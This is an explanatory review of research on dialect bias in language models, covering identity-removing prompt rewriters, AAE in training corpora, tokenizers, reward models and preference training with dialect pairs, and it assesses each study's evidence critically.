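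Zhang and colleagues placed a sentence such as "I am a senior citizen" before the questions in four benchmarks. They used 18 identities covering education, religion, race, career, age and gender. Their measure of bias is the average distance between the score for each identity and the mean score for all of them:

bias = (1/18) × Σ |score for identity − mean score|

With three identities that scored 80%, 82% and 84%, for example, the mean is 82%, the distances are 2, 0 and 2, and the bias is about 1.3 percentage points. These are the results without and with the rewriter, leaving out the optional last stage:

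| Benchmark | What it measures | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.89 → 0.15 | 1.50 → 0.35 | 0.86 → 0.24 |
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult general knowledge | 0.34 → 0.18 | 4.48 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.21 |
| AmbigQA | Covering each meaning of an ambiguous question | 0.40 → 0.11 | 0.65 → 0.17 | 0.47 → 0.13 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | 0.76 → 0.42 | 0.84 → 0.55 | 0.98 → 0.55 |

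The paper reports an average reduction of 66.3%. The first preprint by Zhang and colleagues reported 77.4% and used a different safety benchmark instead of Do-Not-Answer. The change of benchmark explains only part of the difference. The plain average of the 12 reductions in each version is about 69% for the preprint and 65% for the final paper, so the researchers probably also changed how they calculated the average.

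The rewriter was much more reliable than telling the model not to use the user's identity. That instruction increased bias on the safety benchmark in all three models. The rewriter also had little effect on quality, as Llama's scores with it were within one percentage point of its scores on questions with no identity. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer commercial model, the rewriter reduced bias on TruthfulQA from 0.59 to 0.11 points without lowering accuracy.

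In most cases the original bias was below one point, so a large percentage reduction is a small change in accuracy. The setup also made success likely, because the researchers added a separate sentence to each question and deleting it makes all 18 prompts identical again, so the experiment mainly shows that the rewriter can find that sentence.

The researchers also tried three less tidy self-descriptions from actual chatbot conversations: "I am interning at a company", "I was born in 1985" and "As a father". The rewriter reduced the difference in Llama's accuracy between these prompts and one with no identity from 0.81 to 0.05 points, from 2.07 to 0.08 and from 0.93 to 0.17, respectively. This is encouraging, but the questions still came from TruthfulQA, where an internship or a birth year rarely matters.

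Zhang and colleagues left out opinions and recommendations because identity may be relevant to them. Their results therefore don't apply to cases like the Black student asking for college recommendations.

### The same facts, expressed unequally

A user's stated identity might disrupt the facts a model encodes, or it might only change which answer the model gives. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama's activations to distinguish true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones. The best probes were 86 to 87% accurate for every identity, while the accuracy of Llama's answers varied by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the same facts for every identity but expresses them unequally.

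The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Two identities can have the same average probe accuracy even if the probes fail on different questions. A stronger test would take the questions that Llama answered correctly for one user and incorrectly for another, and check whether the probe still found the right answer for both. Averaging the ten best probes may also hide small changes in what the model represents.

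Deleting the identity from the request returned Llama's scores to roughly what they were when no identity was given. This is the more useful evidence for the user, because deleting the identity would be worth doing whichever explanation is right.

### Meaning, dialect and cost

Translating a dialect is riskier than deleting "I am a senior citizen", because the dialect conveys part of the meaning. In AAE, "be" can mark something that happens repeatedly, so "my chest be hurting" describes a recurring pain. A careless rewriter might change this to "my chest is hurting", which describes pain right now. The chatbot would then give advice about a different symptom, and the user might never see the rewritten question. Showing it to them before the chatbot answers would let them correct it, but checking it would take some of the effort the software was supposed to save them.

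The rewriter may also share the bias it is supposed to remove. It is usually a language model itself, and *The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that dialect biases persist throughout the process that produces such models. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a model has to read the identity before judging whether it matters, and its judgments could differ between groups. The 98.8% approval rate covers all the identities together, so it can't rule out such differences.

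Klisura and colleagues warn that translating everything into SAE may reinforce the idea that SAE is the proper way to write. Letting users choose would partly address this concern. In the survey of 104 Black Americans in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, participants mostly wanted chatbots either to use mainstream English or to let users switch between it and AAE. They were more interested in AAE for casual uses such as text messages. A rewriter that removes the dialect from a request also removes a possible clue to which variety the user wants in the response.

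Users who write in African American English (AAE) wouldn't necessarily like having the reply translated back into it. In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), AAE speakers often rated text chatbots that wrote in AAE lower than those that wrote in standard English. They rated spoken chatbots higher when the chatbots had an African American voice and some AAE features. A company could use a translation internally to understand the question and still let the user decide how the reply should sound.

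Rewriting also takes time and money. Zhang and colleagues' system needs at least one extra call to a language model for each request, and more if it adjusts the style and checks the result. Klisura and colleagues' system needs a translation, an answer and a check, plus any revisions. If the company pays for this, that is fairer than charging users for longer prompts, but the company still has to decide whether to rewrite every request or only those that seem to need it. Rewriting only some requests is cheaper but requires software that guesses users' dialects, which some users may not want.

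Rewriting also helps little when the model has to judge the text itself. An employer could convert every cover letter into the same plain SAE before a model rated it, but this would remove both the applicants' dialects and the evidence of how well they write.

### Cues the rewriter never sees

Zhang and colleagues' system handles only identities that users state in the request and doesn't address writing style or earlier conversation. Klisura and colleagues translate only the question. Neither study tested a rewriter that removes both a stated identity and a dialect.

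The rewriter would also have to process the whole prompt, including the chatbot's stored memory. If the software adds a line such as "User is a Black male" after the rewriter has finished, the model still receives that information. The rewriter would also have to select which details to keep for each request, since a user's age may be irrelevant to a question about the euro but essential to one about medication in the next message.

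## Where dialect differences arise in training

To correct the model rather than the prompt, developers need to know which part of training produces its response to dialect. The source could be the training text, the tokenizer, the training on prediction, or the rewards used in post-training. Researchers have found differences between AAE and SAE at each of these stages, but any given difference may not be the reason AAE speakers get worse answers.

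### AAE in the training text

The first stage of training, called pretraining, uses huge collections of documents known as corpora. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 public corpora for AAE, using a classifier that other researchers had developed on tweets. These are the shares of documents that it labeled as AAE in some of them:

| Corpus | Share labeled AAE |
|---|---|
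| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages only) | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| C4 before its word filter | 0.11% |
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |

Even in RedPajama-v2, AAE makes up only about one document in 550. Deas and colleagues conclude that AAE is underrepresented relative to the US population. This comparison is loose, because people who speak AAE often write in SAE and much English text comes from outside the US. Still, no reasonable adjustment would make AAE common in these corpora.

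The classifier also makes many mistakes. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics read a sample of the C4 texts it had labeled as AAE. They found AAE features in 45% of the texts it had rated 50 to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it had rated over 90% likely. Many of the texts without AAE features were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The classifier presumably misses some AAE as well, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

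Much of the AAE that a model learns from may not be authentic. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and others were company posts on social media, one of which included the line "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the documents labeled as AAE in C4 overlapped with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are authentic, but people don't write that way when they ask about a symptom.

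The annotators also judged that 28.9% of the texts were inappropriate for a model to generate and that 24.5% were stereotyping. These two figures are much less reliable because the annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance about appropriateness and no more often than chance about stereotyping.

Filtering training data makes AAE even scarcer. C4's creators removed every document that contained a word on a list of mostly offensive terms. According to Deas and colleagues, this removed 37% of the documents labeled as AAE but less than 8% of all documents.

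Many developers now use automated filters that score each document's language, toxicity or quality. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them on text from RedPajama-v2, and 13 gave lower scores to text labeled as AAE than to text labeled as typical of White writers. This is weaker evidence of bias against AAE than it appears, because the labels may often be wrong. The study used only texts that the dialect classifier labeled with at least 80% confidence, but in C4, fewer than a third of the texts labeled as AAE at that threshold contained any AAE features. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the text labeled as AAE was lists of names and search terms, which a good filter should remove.

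In a second test, which used AAE from known sources, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real conversations higher than both tweets and lyrics. The filters therefore don't reject all AAE equally, but conversation transcripts are rare online. Deas and colleagues suggest that where developers get their text may matter more than how they filter it.

### Cutting words into tokens

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle, a researcher at the University of Oxford, looked for dialect differences in the later steps. The first is tokenization. A tokenizer stores common words whole and cuts rarer ones into pieces, so "building" might be one token and "buildin'" three. A standard measure of this is

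fertility = number of tokens / number of words

In the tweet pairs that Hofmann and colleagues used, the AAE versions averaged seven more tokens per 100 words than the SAE versions. Companies that charge by the token would therefore charge slightly more for an AAE message than for an SAE message with the same number of words.

The extra tokens may not explain worse answers, though. Messages that a program had converted into Indian and Singaporean English took fewer tokens than the same messages in SAE. Yet Pan and colleagues found that features of Singaporean English lowered accuracy.

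To study accuracy, Elle used a revised version of ReDial, a set of reasoning questions in both dialects. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, created it by hiring 13 AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven existing tests of programming, logic, mathematics and planning. The AAE speakers checked each other's versions for naturalness, and other people checked that no essential information had changed. These are some of Elle's results when the models reasoned step by step:

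| Model | SAE | AAE | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |

All eight models that Elle tested were less accurate on the AAE questions overall. If the tokenizer caused this gap, the gap should shrink when the tokenizer treats both dialects the same way. To test this, Elle gave nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters the same questions one character at a time, so that "building" and "buildin'" both arrived as separate letters. The models kept the same parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The accuracy gap narrowed in four models and widened in five, with no significant change overall.

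The test is less decisive than it seems because reading single characters badly disrupts some models. *Broken Tokens?* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that the method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU exam questions by 24.0 points, from 68.2%, while Qwen2.5 7B lost only 7.3 points. A disruption several times as large as the dialect gap could easily hide a change in that gap.

The models had also been trained with their usual tokenizers. If splitting "buildin'" into pieces made the word harder to learn during pretraining, giving the models individual letters afterwards wouldn't fix that. The test is therefore evidence against a tokenizer effect when the model is answering, but not during training.

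Comparing models with different tokenizers would be more informative. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) did this with BERT, a small, older model rather than a modern chatbot. On language tasks reworded with dialect features, two ways of splitting the text scored 79.0 and 78.8, a negligible difference. A larger vocabulary of tokens helped on tasks that required the model to notice variation in language.

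### How well models predict AAE

Pretraining works by reducing the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens in the document. Elle measured the loss on the ReDial questions in nine base models, which are models that have not yet had post-training. Every model had a higher loss on the AAE versions. The average gap was about 0.56 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and it ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Since e^0.56 is about 1.75, the models gave a typical token in the SAE questions about 1.75 times as much probability as one in the AAE questions.

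Larger models have a similar gap. Lin and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 17.5 on the AAE questions and 9.4 on the SAE ones, a ratio of about 1.9.

Dialect may not be the only reason for the difference between SAE and AAE results. The SAE questions come from public tests, so some may have been in the models' training data, while the AAE versions were new. Training on a question makes its wording easier for a model to predict and may also let the model reproduce its answer. ReDial uses a generic name for the function in each programming question, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

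Elle next tested whether AAE lowers accuracy only because it is harder to predict. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters in an SAE question roughly doubled its perplexity, while rewriting the question in AAE multiplied it by about 1.65. If predictability alone explained the drop in accuracy, the deletions should have lowered it more than AAE did. Instead, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, while the deletions and translations into other languages lowered it by only 0.04 to 1.23 points.

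The figure 3.09 also appears in Elle's separate results for GPT-5.5, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The number is plausible either way, because the average loss across all models and settings in those results is about 3.4 points.

Similarly, when Lin and colleagues added errors to the SAE questions until they were as hard to predict as the AAE ones, the two larger models they tested this way still did worse on AAE. Using a program to add AAE grammar to the SAE questions also didn't reproduce the full drop in performance.

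AAE speakers' rewrites differ from random errors in predictability, and they also change a question's structure and the wording of its instructions, which random errors leave in place. For example, "Encode the final answer" became "wrap that answer up". In one programming question, GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement and missed that it specified the function's name. A function with the wrong name can fail an automatic test even if its logic is correct.

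This is still a failure to understand AAE, and the user still gets code that doesn't work. But some of the loss might appear if people rephrased the questions just as freely in casual SAE. Neither study included that comparison, so the results can't separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of informal rewriting.

### What a model would learn from each version

Elle's most striking claim concerns gradients. For each document, training calculates how a small change in every parameter would change the loss. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient, and training uses it to adjust the parameters. If a model learned the same thing from two documents, their gradients should point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

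similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| × |g₂|)

The top line multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

In a hypothetical model with only two parameters, suppose a question in SAE has the gradient (3, 4), the same question in AAE has (−3, 4), and a different question in SAE has (5, 0). Each gradient has a length of 5, so the cosine similarity between the two versions of the first question is (−9 + 16) / 25 = 0.28, while the similarity between the two SAE questions is 15 / 25 = 0.60. Training on the AAE version of the first question would push the first parameter in the opposite direction from training on the SAE version.

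Elle found this pattern in the nine base models, after compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers. The similarity averaged 0.35 for the SAE and AAE versions of the same question and 0.57 for two different SAE questions. Elle expressed the difference as a z-score:

z = (mean for matched pairs − mean for unrelated pairs) / standard deviation for unrelated pairs

The standard deviation was 0.10, so the rounded averages give a z-score of about −2.2. Elle reports −2.64, probably because the paper averages separate scores for each model and task. Elle concludes that changing the dialect can disturb learning more than changing the content.

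The same comparison with damaged copies of the SAE questions casts doubt on that conclusion:

| Text compared with an SAE question | Similarity | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| A different SAE question | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| The same question, 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 | −1.06 |
| The same question, 5% extra characters | 0.47 | −1.40 |
| The same question, 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 | −2.58 |
| The same question in AAE | 0.35 | −2.64 |
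| The same question, random capitals | 0.34 | −2.88 |
| The same question, alternating capitals | 0.29 | −3.36 |

By this measure, a copy with one character in 20 replaced is less like the original than a different question is. Different questions may score so high because they share wording. In Lin and colleagues' examples, SAE mathematics questions from two sources both begin "Given a mathematics problem, determine the answer." The planning questions share several sentences about the order of steps and the shortest possible time. The AAE speakers reworded these passages. Elle removed or edited some instructions, but the planning questions appear to have kept much of their shared text.

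A fairer baseline would compare an SAE question with a different question in AAE. If those pairs averaged a similarity of 0.20, for instance, the 0.35 for matched pairs would mean the models picked up the shared content across dialects. Elle doesn't report this comparison.

The result may also be typical of less capable models. Elle took the method from *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026), which compared 1,000 web texts with their translations and with damaged copies. In the weaker models, several kinds of copy were no more similar to the original than an unrelated text was, and some were less similar. In more capable models, the copies were consistently more similar to the original than unrelated texts were. The largest model Elle used for this test had 12 billion parameters, so Elle's result may be weaker or absent in the best current models.

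Even with a better baseline, different gradients wouldn't mean that AAE is "harder to learn from", as Elle's abstract puts it. A text in AAE could teach a model AAE grammar, which the SAE version can't, and that alone would make the gradients differ. The similarity scores were also almost uncorrelated with whether a model answered both versions correctly (r = −0.013). Elle takes this as a sign that dialect distorts learning on easy and hard questions alike, but it could equally mean that the measure has little to do with the accuracy gap.

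### What reward models score

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models, which guide post-training, and Elle tested another ten. Their results appear to conflict, but they changed different parts of the text:

| Study | What differed in dialect | How the AAE was produced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues | The question and both possible answers | By a program | Average accuracy 4 points lower in AAE |
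| Mire and colleagues | The answer | By a program | All 17 models scored SAE higher |
| Mire and colleagues | A text with no question | By people | Six scored SAE higher, nine scored AAE higher, two showed no clear difference |
| Elle | The question | By people | SAE higher on programming, AAE higher on logic and planning |

Accuracy in the first row is how often a reward model gave the higher score to the answer that the test's creators had marked as better. It was lower in AAE for all 17 models, significantly so for 12. For example, given the SAE question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN. When the program translated the question into "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and translated the answers too, the model scored "1234" above the refusal.

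The general penalty on AAE depends heavily on how the AAE was produced. Every reward model heavily penalized AAE written by a program, but six penalized human-written AAE and nine favored it. The program changed both grammar and spelling, and AAE-speaking linguistics students in an earlier evaluation rated its spelling changes only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have been penalizing awkward text. But the human-written texts were mostly tweets with no question before them, which is not what reward models normally score, so neither test establishes how they treat natural answers in AAE.

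Elle kept the correct answer fixed and changed only the dialect of the question. The measure was

Δr = score after the SAE question − score after the AAE question

Averaged over the ten models, Δr was +0.43 for programming, +0.04 for mathematics, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. All the effects were small, and the one for mathematics was not significant. The direction also depended on how the starting model had been trained. A reward model that the Allen Institute for AI built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged +0.41, while one built on the post-trained version averaged −0.19.

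These shifts may matter little in training, which usually depends on how the answers to the same question compare. Suppose a good answer to an SAE question scores 2.0 and a bad one scores 1.0. If both scores drop by 0.4 when the question is in AAE, the good answer still scores 1.0 higher, and the chatbot learns the same preference. The question's dialect does harm when it changes which answer scores higher, or by how much.

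The accuracy test by Mire and colleagues is therefore more relevant, but they translated the answers into AAE too, while chatbots mostly reply in SAE. A better test, which neither study reports, would put AAE questions before the original SAE answers and check whether the better answer still scored higher.

Elle also scored single words as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words found only in the dialect texts scored higher on average than words found only in the SAE texts. Elle concludes that reward models don't simply penalize dialect words. But the words scored included "wanna" and "lil" from the dialect texts and "Calculate" and "regardless" from the SAE texts. None of these is a sensible answer, so the result is weak evidence of which dialect a reward model would favor in a real reply.

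### Finding the cause

Elle acknowledges that the study involved no training and so can't identify when the disparities arise, but the paper still concludes that the dialect tax accumulates at every step. To show that, Elle would have to measure the same harm after each step and find it growing. The study instead measures tokenization in tokens per word, prediction in nats, learning in cosine similarity, and rewards in points on scales that vary between models. These quantities can't be added together, and some may have no effect on the answers.

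The evidence indicates that post-training can't be the only source of the difference. The base models predicted AAE less well before post-training, and Hofmann and colleagues found covert prejudice in GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback. The scarcity of AAE in pretraining corpora could plausibly explain both findings, but none of these studies compared models trained on different amounts of AAE.

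A training experiment could test whether a lack of African American English (AAE) in the training text causes the accuracy gap. Researchers would train three copies of a model identically except for the text. The first would get the usual text. In the second, authentic AAE would replace some of that text, and in the third, the same amount of casual Standard American English (SAE) would replace it. If the gap shrank only in the copy trained on added AAE, the lack of AAE would be a cause. If it shrank just as much with casual SAE, the main problem would be informal language. Researchers could test filters, tokenizers and preference data in the same way, changing one at a time.

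*DiaLLM* (2026) describes an experiment of roughly this kind, which continued the pretraining of existing models on about 20 million tokens of regional English, including Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean varieties. AAE is not among the varieties it lists. Modern models are pretrained on a trillion or more tokens, so a weak effect from 20 million wouldn't rule out a larger one from more text.

Enough dialect text is hard to collect, and Lin and colleagues gave this as their reason for not running training experiments. Repeating the same documents may not solve the problem. Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters and found that repeating a limited set of documents did little harm to the smallest but increasingly harmed the larger ones. They also found that near-duplicates appeared in text written by language models at about a tenth of the corpus size at which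 they appeared in ordinary web text. A small pilot study could therefore underestimate the harm that repeated or model-written African American English would do to a full-sized model.

Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more AAE from the web without AAE speakers' consent and involvement could also threaten their privacy and teach models more caricatures of how they speak. Preference training needs much less text than pretraining, so it is an easier place to start adding dialect, and researchers have already tried this.

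## Adding dialect to the data used in preference training

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, added dialect to preference data, retrained a small model and measured whether it then answered in the user's dialect. Because they changed the data themselves, they can attribute the change in replies to the added dialect. They didn't test whether AAE speakers get more accurate answers or fairer judgments.

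They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method. Each training example has a request, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. If the model starts out giving both replies the same probability and ends up giving the preferred one three times as much, it has learned to favor whatever sets the preferred reply apart. The model learns directly from the pairs, so DPO needs no separate reward model. A pair with two SAE replies may teach a model to be clearer or more polite, but it teaches nothing directly about replying in a dialect.

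### How closely replies match the user

Before retraining any models, Kou and colleagues studied 10 series of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each series' developers had released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, so comparing consecutive copies shows what a stage changed. The stages were fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO, and in most series a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

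The researchers wrote 287 requests in SAE and used a program to convert them into British, Australian and Appalachian English, AAE, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin. They also made informal and formal SAE versions. One AAE request mentions a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies" and asks "Do y'all have any tips".

Their measure of matching is the convergence ratio. For AAE it is

ratio = (AAE rate in replies to AAE requests − AAE rate in replies to SAE requests) / (AAE rate in AAE requests − AAE rate in SAE requests)

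The rate is how often an AAE feature appears in the places where it could. Suppose it is 50% in the AAE requests and 0% in the SAE ones, and the replies to them have rates of 6% and 1%. The ratio is then (6 − 1) / (50 − 0), or 0.10. A ratio of 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means that they don't differ. The researchers left out phrases copied from the request. For spelling, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin, they counted features per 100 words instead of using this rate.

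These are the ratios for one of the open models and for five commercial chatbots, which answered 100 requests in each variety:

| Model | British spelling | AAE | Singlish | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B before post-training | 0.171 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| OLMo-2-7B after post-training | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 0.187 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.116 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.207 | −0.003 | 0.020 | 0.148 |
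| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.070 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.190 | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.385 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.191 | 0.007 | 0.119 | 0.502 |

Post-training moved the open models' replies toward Standard English for everyone. In all 10 series, DPO made the models match informal writing less, and in nine it made them match British spelling less. The models still answered formal requests more formally, so they hadn't simply become more formal overall.

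The AAE figures suggest that post-training had little matching to remove, but that depends on the test. With AAE tweets by real people, OLMo-2-7B's ratio ranged from 0.003 to 0.150 before post-training, depending on the prompt format, and was below 0.01 afterward.

The models could still write in AAE. When a system prompt named the dialect and instructed OLMo-2-7B to reply in it, the model used AAE features at about 57% of the rate in authentic text. Instructing it only to match the user's style made little difference for AAE users, raising the ratio from 0.001 to 0.003. The same instruction raised the ratio for British spelling from 0.058 to 0.104.

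### What preference training favored

Two models can both answer everyone in SAE and still have learned different preferences. To look for such differences, Kou and colleagues took pairs of replies with the same content, one in SAE and one with the user's dialect features, and measured how much DPO had changed the probability of each. They call the result the matching bonus. Here is an invented example, in which each number is the change in the average log probability per token:

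| Request | AAE reply | SAE reply | AAE minus SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| In AAE | +0.01 | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| In SAE | +0.02 | +0.04 | −0.02 |

The bonus is −0.04 − (−0.02) = −0.02. In this example, training shifted the model away from AAE replies in general, and more so when the user had written in AAE. Subtracting the SAE row removes the general effect and leaves the part that depends on the user's dialect.

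For OLMo-2-7B, the bonus was −0.018 for AAE and 0.002 for British spelling. The AAE bonus was negative in nine of the 10 series, while the bonuses for British and Australian spelling were mostly close to zero. In most of the series, then, DPO discouraged matching AAE and had little effect on matching British spelling. This description is more precise than Kou and colleagues' statement that DPO "favors" matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish.

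After adjusting for the length of each reply and how likely it was before DPO, the difference between the two spellings and the two dialects averaged 0.020 and was positive in all 10 series. Without the adjustment, the largest OLMo-2 model showed the opposite pattern, apparently because DPO had made unlikely replies of all kinds more likely in that model.

The "all 10" result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers added that analysis after registering their plans. The registered analysis gave an average difference of 0.006 (confidence interval −0.030 to 0.041) and a clearly positive result in only two series.

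The researchers can't say whether social prestige explains the difference. They compared spelling in the prestigious varieties with grammar and vocabulary in the others, and a model may simply learn to match "colour" more easily than "who keep dragging". Comparing British grammar with AAE grammar would be a fairer test.

They also predicted that the gap between prestigious and stigmatized varieties would grow most during DPO. But in the replies, it shrank in all 10 series because the models also stopped matching British spelling and informal writing.

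### Adding pairs that reward dialect

Fewer than 1% of the prompts in the preference data that Kou and colleagues checked contained a detectable AAE or Singlish feature. To test whether more dialect would change the replies, they repeated DPO on OLMo-2-1B using 120,000 of its original pairs plus some new ones. Each new pair had a request in AAE or Singlish, a preferred reply in the same dialect, and a rejected reply that was the SAE version of the preferred one. They trained control models on the same requests with two SAE replies.

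The program used only some features of each dialect in the new pairs. The researchers then measured matching on the features they had held back, so a model couldn't score well just by repeating what it had seen:

| New pairs | Share of all pairs | Ratio with dialect pairs | Ratio with control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.001 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.001 | – |
| 5,000 | 4% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
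| 20,000 | 14% | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 60,000 | 33% | 0.047 | 0.005 |

The researchers had predicted a steady rise, but found no detectable gain with up to 20,000 pairs. They then added the test with 60,000 pairs, which wasn't in the original plan. All four training runs with 60,000 pairs showed a gain, but its size ranged from 0.023 to 0.090.

The extra pairs also made the model use more dialect with SAE users, whose replies gained between 0.10 and 1.06 dialect features per 100 words. Singlish users got replies with up to nine times their own rate of the trained features, while AAE users got less than half of theirs. This is probably due in large part to the design of the pairs, since every new pair rewarded dialect and none showed the model when to stop or when not to use it.

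### Calibrated pairs

Kou and colleagues' solution, which they call calibrated accommodation pairs, adds that missing information. They start with the model's own reply to the SAE version of a request. A program then makes two dialect versions of this reply, one with features at roughly the user's own rate and one with features in every sentence. The three replies are combined into pairs like this:

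| Request | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | What the pair teaches | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In dialect | Dialect at the user's rate | SAE | Match the user | Half |
| In dialect | Dialect at the user's rate | Dialect in every sentence | Don't exaggerate | A quarter |
| In SAE | SAE | Dialect in every sentence | Don't impose dialect | A quarter |

They trained OLMo-2-1B on 60,000 of these pairs along with the 120,000 original ones, and tested it on 300 new requests. "One-sided" in this table means the earlier pairs, which only rewarded dialect:

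| Outcome | Control | One-sided | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for AAE and Singlish features held back from training | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| Ratio for Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.155 |
| Trained features in AAE replies, relative to the user's rate | 0% | 18% | 17% |
| Trained features in Singlish replies, relative to the user's rate | 0% | 259% | 79% |
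| Dialect features per 100 words in replies to SAE users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Dialect features per 100 words after a request for Standard English | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy on a test of following instructions | 58.4% | 58.0% | 60.4% |

The calibrated pairs increased matching without adding dialect to SAE users' replies. The model also matched two varieties that weren't in the new pairs, although the program uses some of the same rules for Appalachian English and AAE.

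The calibrated pairs' large lead in the first row is misleading because the researchers built the one-sided pairs before fixing a formatting problem. When they rebuilt them with the newer program, one-sided pairs raised the ratio by 0.201 over the control, slightly more than the 0.173 from calibrated pairs. But training on the rebuilt pairs still put dialect into replies to SAE users, and Singlish replies used the trained features at about 10 times the user's rate. The advantage of calibrated pairs is therefore that they limit this overuse of dialect.

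The restraint comes from the pairs that discourage exaggeration. Retraining without them raised the ratio by 0.583, but replies had over seven dialect features per 100 words even when the user had asked for Standard English. Without the SAE requests, the ratio hardly rose. It is unclear why, since one-sided pairs raised it without any SAE requests. Training on the matched replies as ordinary examples, with no rejected replies, had no effect on the ratio.

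Calibrated pairs met only two of the five criteria set in advance. They increased matching by the required minimum and didn't reduce the model's ability to follow instructions. They weren't clearly better than one-sided pairs at matching the user's rate, and they were worse at adjusting when the same request contained more or less Singlish. They also failed the criterion that matters most to users, which concerns requests for Standard English. Someone who writes in AAE and asks for a reply in Standard English may still get some dialect.

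The method worked less well on Qwen3-8B, a larger model. Calibrated pairs raised its ratio by 0.017, just short of the minimum of 0.02, while one-sided pairs raised it by 0.154. For this model, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have weakened the effect but didn't prevent the model from learning from one-sided pairs. A program wrote the requests behind these results, so the method's effect on real AAE speakers' messages is unknown.

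If calibrated pairs worked perfectly, they would increase one demographic-linked difference. The model would reply to AAE and SAE speakers in their own dialects instead of answering everyone in SAE. Whether that is welcome personalization depends on what users want.

### Whether dialect training reduces the accuracy gap

Dialect training could also help AAE speakers by making models better at understanding them. *DiaLLM* provides some evidence on this, because it reports scores on a set of language tasks in SAE and on AAE versions of them. After the extra pretraining on regional English, the researchers fine-tuned three models on ordinary answers. They then applied DPO with pairs that preferred Australian, Indian or Northern British English to Standard English. These are the scores before any of this training and after all of it:

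| Model | SAE tasks | AAE tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 → 63.6 | 56.1 → 64.8 | 12.3 → −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 → 49.5 | 43.2 → 44.1 | 9.7 → 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 → 51.0 | 52.8 → 45.1 | 10.0 → 5.9 |

The gap narrowed in all three models, but only Qwen became much better at the AAE tasks. Llama's gap shrank mainly because its SAE score fell. Gemma became worse at both, so an AAE speaker would have been better off with the original model. Qwen's result is a little odd, since a model has no obvious reason to do better on the AAE versions of the same tasks, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same tasks.

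DPO contributed little to these changes, moving the AAE scores by no more than 1.4 points from their levels after fine-tuning. In another version of the experiment, where each model trained on a single variety, DPO lowered the AAE scores of every Qwen and Gemma model and raised those of every Llama model. None of the preference pairs contained AAE, so the experiment doesn't show how pairs with AAE would affect the scores.

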